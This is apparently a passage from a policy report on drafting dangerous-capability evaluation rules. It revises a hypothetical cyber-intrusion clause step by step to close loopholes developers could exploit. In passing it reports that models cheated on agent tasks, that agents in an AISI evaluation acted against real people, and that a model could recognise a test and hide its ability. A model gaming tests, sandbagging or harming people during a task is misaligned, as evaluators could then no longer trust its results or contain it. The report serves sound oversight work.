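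Biological testing combines written questions with trials that involve people. Evaluators should test the model both with and without safeguards, since either version can score higher. Drafters can use ordinary statistics to set a minimum number of participants for the trials. If 10% of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Statistics can't determine how long participants should work or which laboratory tasks can stand in for a dangerous one. NIST's guidance on such trials is still a draft, so drafters should leave those choices to guidance that can be revised.

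In autonomy testing, evaluators know how to avoid a broken set-up but often lack sound tasks. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. Cheating also kept METR from getting a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requiring more attempts at tasks with these problems would make the score more precise but no more meaningful. For now, a drafter can set minimums for the set-up, require someone to check that each task works, and put more of the remaining effort into open-ended search.

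## One requirement rewritten step by step

The clause below is invented, but real outcome-only requirements have much the same form:

> The developer shall evaluate, using appropriate methods, whether the model can carry out a multi-step network intrusion, and shall not deploy it if it can.

A cost-cutting developer can comply in an afternoon by having an engineer describe a company network in a chat window, ask the model to break in, and record that it produced only advice. A model without tools can't access a network, so no model would fail this test.

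That test costs about $400, assuming, as this example does throughout, that staff time costs $800 a day. The token price of about $2.30 per million comes from Zero Energy, UK AISI's newest *cyber range* (a simulated network that models try to take over). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

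To see what each version of the clause would catch, suppose the developer's model is about as good at hacking as an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts but couldn't complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The calculations below assume that the developer's model takes over one test network in 30% of attempts and never takes over two others.

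### Pass 1: the claim and the threshold

"Multi-step network intrusion" could mean two commands or two weeks of work. The first revision replaces the whole clause:

> 1. The developer shall not release a model without regulator-approved safeguards unless it shows that the model has less than a 10% chance per attempt of taking over a simulated company network without human help. The model starts with a connection to the network and no passwords. It succeeds if it gains administrator control of the whole network. A skilled attacker must be able to do the same in 20 hours or less.

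The 20 hours have to be a maximum. If the clause said "at least 20 hours", the developer could choose a network that would take an expert a year.

The model's starting position matters too. In Zero Energy, AISI meant the models to break in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems directly. AISI now plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

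The revision also replaces the ban with a duty to add safeguards. A ban gives the developer the strongest reason to test weakly, and it would also cover models that companies already offer. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end. The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

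The cheapest remaining test is a single attempt on a small network that the developer builds itself. The test costs about $8,000, assuming one engineer needs ten days to build the network. The developer gives the model a command line and 2 million tokens, which adds a few dollars. The model will almost certainly fail, since AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. It might also fail because the network is broken.

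### Pass 2: named mechanisms and minimums

> 2. Evaluators shall test the version that the developer intends to release, with its safeguards off and its refusals removed, on three networks that the regulator supplies, each with a list of milestones. They shall make at least ten attempts on each network. In every attempt, they shall give the model a command line, standard attack tools, a way to carry notes and reasoning through the whole run, and at least 100 million tokens. If the public can download the model or customers can fine-tune it, evaluators shall first fine-tune it on solved practice tasks. The networks shall have no connection to the internet.

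The ten attempts and 100 million tokens match AISI's settings for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, where performance was still rising at the limit. It also matters which version evaluators test, because the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The last sentence is there for safety, because a clause that makes developers test without safeguards should also make them contain the model. According to AISI, evaluators commonly turned safeguards off and gave models internet access to measure their maximum capability. In August, the institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute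 paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests.

Containment puts the model at a disadvantage, because real attackers can look things up online. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and both Astra models still solved it, so the disadvantage doesn't always prevent success. Evaluators can reduce it by providing offline copies of manuals and software.

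An attempt that uses all 100 million tokens costs about $230, so 30 attempts cost about $6,900. Assuming two engineers also work for ten days, the total is about $23,000. The regulator's costs are much higher. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Assuming five people did that work, one network costs about $400,000, although every developer can then use it.

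A developer can meet all of these minimums with a set-up that doesn't work. For example, all 30 attempts could fail because the summaries from compaction leave out a password that the model found earlier.

### Pass 3: a positive control

> 3. Evaluators shall first run the same set-up on a reference model. The regulator shall choose a model that an independent team has seen succeed in almost every attempt on the same networks. The developer shall not tell the staff who run the attempts which model they are testing. If the reference model succeeds in fewer than nine of ten attempts on any network, the new model's result does not count.

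Such a control could use GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. Half of its runs on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens or more, so a set-up that stopped every run at 50 million would fail the control. A set-up in which half the attempts crash would have about a 1% chance of reaching nine successes in ten attempts. But the regulator would need a longer record than AISI's before relying on this model, because 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

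A successful control also shows that the network can be taken over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. That failure is more informative because two other models solved the range.

A developer is unlikely to get a competitor's model with its safeguards off, but it could use an older model of its own that outsiders have already tested. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects anyone to be able to download models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's in 2027. That would be bad for network owners, but it would give evaluators a common reference model.

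The control adds 30 runs at $168 each and an assumed five days for the two engineers. The cheapest test now costs about $36,000.

The developer can still choose how to count. If it averages the results from the three networks, its model stays below 10% with up to two successes in 30 attempts, which gives it a 38% chance of passing. If the developer can also discard one success as a technical fault, three successes in 30 become two in 29, or 7%, and the chance of passing rises to 65%.

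### Pass 4: scoring and stopping rules

Paragraph 2 now requires 32 attempts on each network instead of ten, and a new paragraph fixes how to count them:

> 4. The developer shall register the number of attempts with the regulator before the first attempt. The developer meets paragraph 1 only if the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is below 9% on every network. An unplanned route counts as a success if it lies inside the simulated network. If a technical fault ends an attempt early, or the model attacks the scoring software, evaluators shall fix the problem and repeat the attempt, but any success before the fault still counts. If the average number of milestones reached rises by more than one between 50 million and 100 million tokens, evaluators shall double the token budget and repeat the attempts.

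The limit is 9% instead of 10% because a set-up can pass the control even if it detects only nine-tenths of a known ability. With no successes in 32 attempts, the upper bound is just under 9%.

The sentence about unplanned routes covers cases like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. Real networks have misconfigured routers too, so a model that finds one has shown a relevant skill. But a developer could call the Zero Energy router a flaw in the test and throw out every success that depended on it.

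The milestone rule catches models that fail but are still making progress when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues similarly compare the score at a budget limit with the score at half that budget, and they count growth as weak if it is below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step network, one extra milestone from a doubling of tokens is about 3 percentage points, so the milestone rule is much more lenient than theirs. A stricter rule would often force developers to repeat a test because of chance variation.

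Safe models can easily fail under this scoring rule. A model with a 1% success rate on each network has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in 96 attempts, and one success is enough to fail. A developer that expects this can reduce the risk of failing to about 25% by registering 51 attempts per network, which allows one success on each.

The cheapest test now costs about $56,000, assuming the two engineers spend three more days checking runs. The new model's 96 attempts would cost $41,000 instead of $22,000 if each run cost $429, the median for GPT-6 Astra.

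This version would almost certainly catch the imaginary model if the set-up suited it. But the developer can choose a scaffold that works well with the reference model and badly with its own model. If that lowers the model's success rate from 30% to 3%, the model has a 38% chance of passing.

### Pass 5: evidence and re-testing

> 5. Before release, the developer shall give the regulator every transcript, all settings, the control results and the scores at 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. If any of these is missing, the result does not count. The regulator shall choose an outside evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers. The evaluator shall have at least 20 business days and the right to fine-tune the model. It shall repeat the test with its own set-up on the same three networks and on one that the developer has not seen, and may add any other method. If the evaluator's result does not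 also meet paragraph 4, the model needs the safeguards in paragraph 1.

The re-test costs about $88,000, which includes an assumed $20,000 for fine-tuning and 20 days' work by two people. The developer's own test and an assumed $8,000 for reporting bring the total to about $152,000. That is around 3% of the $5 million that an unwelcome result cost the developer in the report's main example.

The table shows the cheapest test that remains after each pass. The costs are estimates based on the assumptions above. The last column gives the imaginary model's chance of passing.

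| Version | Cheapest remaining test | Approximate cost | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | A chat about how to break into a network | $400 | Certain |
| 1. Claim and threshold | One attempt with 2 million tokens on a home-made network | $8,000 | Almost certain |
| 2. Mechanisms and minimums | Ten long attempts on each of three networks, in a set-up that nobody has checked | $23,000 | Certain if the set-up is broken |
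| 3. Positive control | The same attempts in a set-up that works for the reference model, with favourable counting | $36,000 | 65% |
| 4. Scoring and stopping rules | 32 attempts per network with fixed counting, in an unsuitable scaffold | $56,000 | 38% |
| 5. Evidence and re-testing | The same test, with full records and a re-test | $152,000 | 14% if the evaluator's set-up is equally unsuitable, otherwise close to zero |

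The final clause could still miss a model that recognises the test and hides its ability from both teams. It also doesn't test whether a model can help a human attacker or trick an employee into giving up a password. AISI didn't measure help to human attackers in Zero Energy either. Better scaffolds may also appear after release.

### A hostile reading of the final clause

A developer looking for savings would next examine the words that the five paragraphs leave undefined.

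| Words | Cheap interpretation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "release" | A preview for selected customers is not a release | Close it: cover any use by people outside the company |
| "safeguards that the regulator has approved" | A filter that nobody has tried to break | Close it: write a separate requirement for testing safeguards |
| "without human help" | The run ends when the model stops to ask a question | Close it: an automatic message tells the model to continue |
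| "administrator control of the whole network" | Control of all but one machine is a failure | Close it: name the account that the model has to capture, as AISI did |
| "refusals removed" | Crude retraining that also damages the model's skills | Close it: the altered version must match the original on harmless practice tasks |
| "at least 100 million tokens" | A 12-hour time limit that ends the run first | Close it: no other limit may end a run early |
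| "solved practice tasks" | Fine-tuning on a dozen poor examples | Close it: continue until another round adds less than two points |
| "standard attack tools" | A thin or outdated collection | Equivalence clause: Kali Linux, the security toolkit used in Zero Energy, or something as good |
| "a way to carry notes and reasoning" | Summaries that lose important details | Equivalence clause: a named public tool, or something as good |
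| "technical fault" | Any slow or awkward run | Evaluator's judgement, made without seeing whether the run succeeded |
| "any other method" | The evaluator adds nothing | Evaluator's judgement, with a log of what it tried |

A developer can easily get around a generous token minimum by setting a time limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a 12-hour limit would have cut off at least half of its attempts, however many tokens they had left.

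The two items left to an equivalence clause are tools that will probably improve. A recital in the European Commission's Code already supports recognising alternative means that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently, but it doesn't specify who judges this. Here, the positive control provides a way to decide:

> The developer may use a different tool if, before the test, the regulator has accepted evidence that the reference model does at least as well with that tool.

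More detailed wording would do little for the last two rows, because nobody can list every possible fault or every useful method in advance.

### Twelve questions for judging a finished evaluation

Someone judging an evaluation may have only the developer's report and no say over how the rule was written. These questions apply to any evaluation used to support a claim that a model can't do something. One warning sign doesn't prove the result is wrong, but the developer should have to explain it.

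| Question | Sign of a weak test |
|---|---|
| 1. What claim does the result support? | A score with no stated claim, or a comparison between models presented as a limit on what one can do |
| 2. Which version of the model did evaluators test? | Only a product name, or a checkpoint older than the release |
| 3. Could the model act as a real attacker would? | Written questions in place of an attack, or no command line |
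| 4. Did the score stop rising before the budget ran out? | One score at one budget |
| 5. How many attempts did the model get? | A claim of inability based on ten failures or fewer |
| 6. Did the model refuse or give up? | No count of refusals, or many short failed runs |
| 7. Has the same set-up found this ability in another model? | No reference model, or one tested with better tools |
| 8. Can anyone complete the tasks? | No recorded solution, and a score of zero for every model |
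| 9. When did the developer fix the scoring rules? | No registered plan, or one dated after the first run |
| 10. Does the report account for every run? | Fewer runs in the results than in the plan |
| 11. Has anyone read the failed transcripts? | Failures without stated causes |
| 12. What did an independent re-test find? | No re-test, or one by an evaluator that the developer chose and gave a week of ordinary access |
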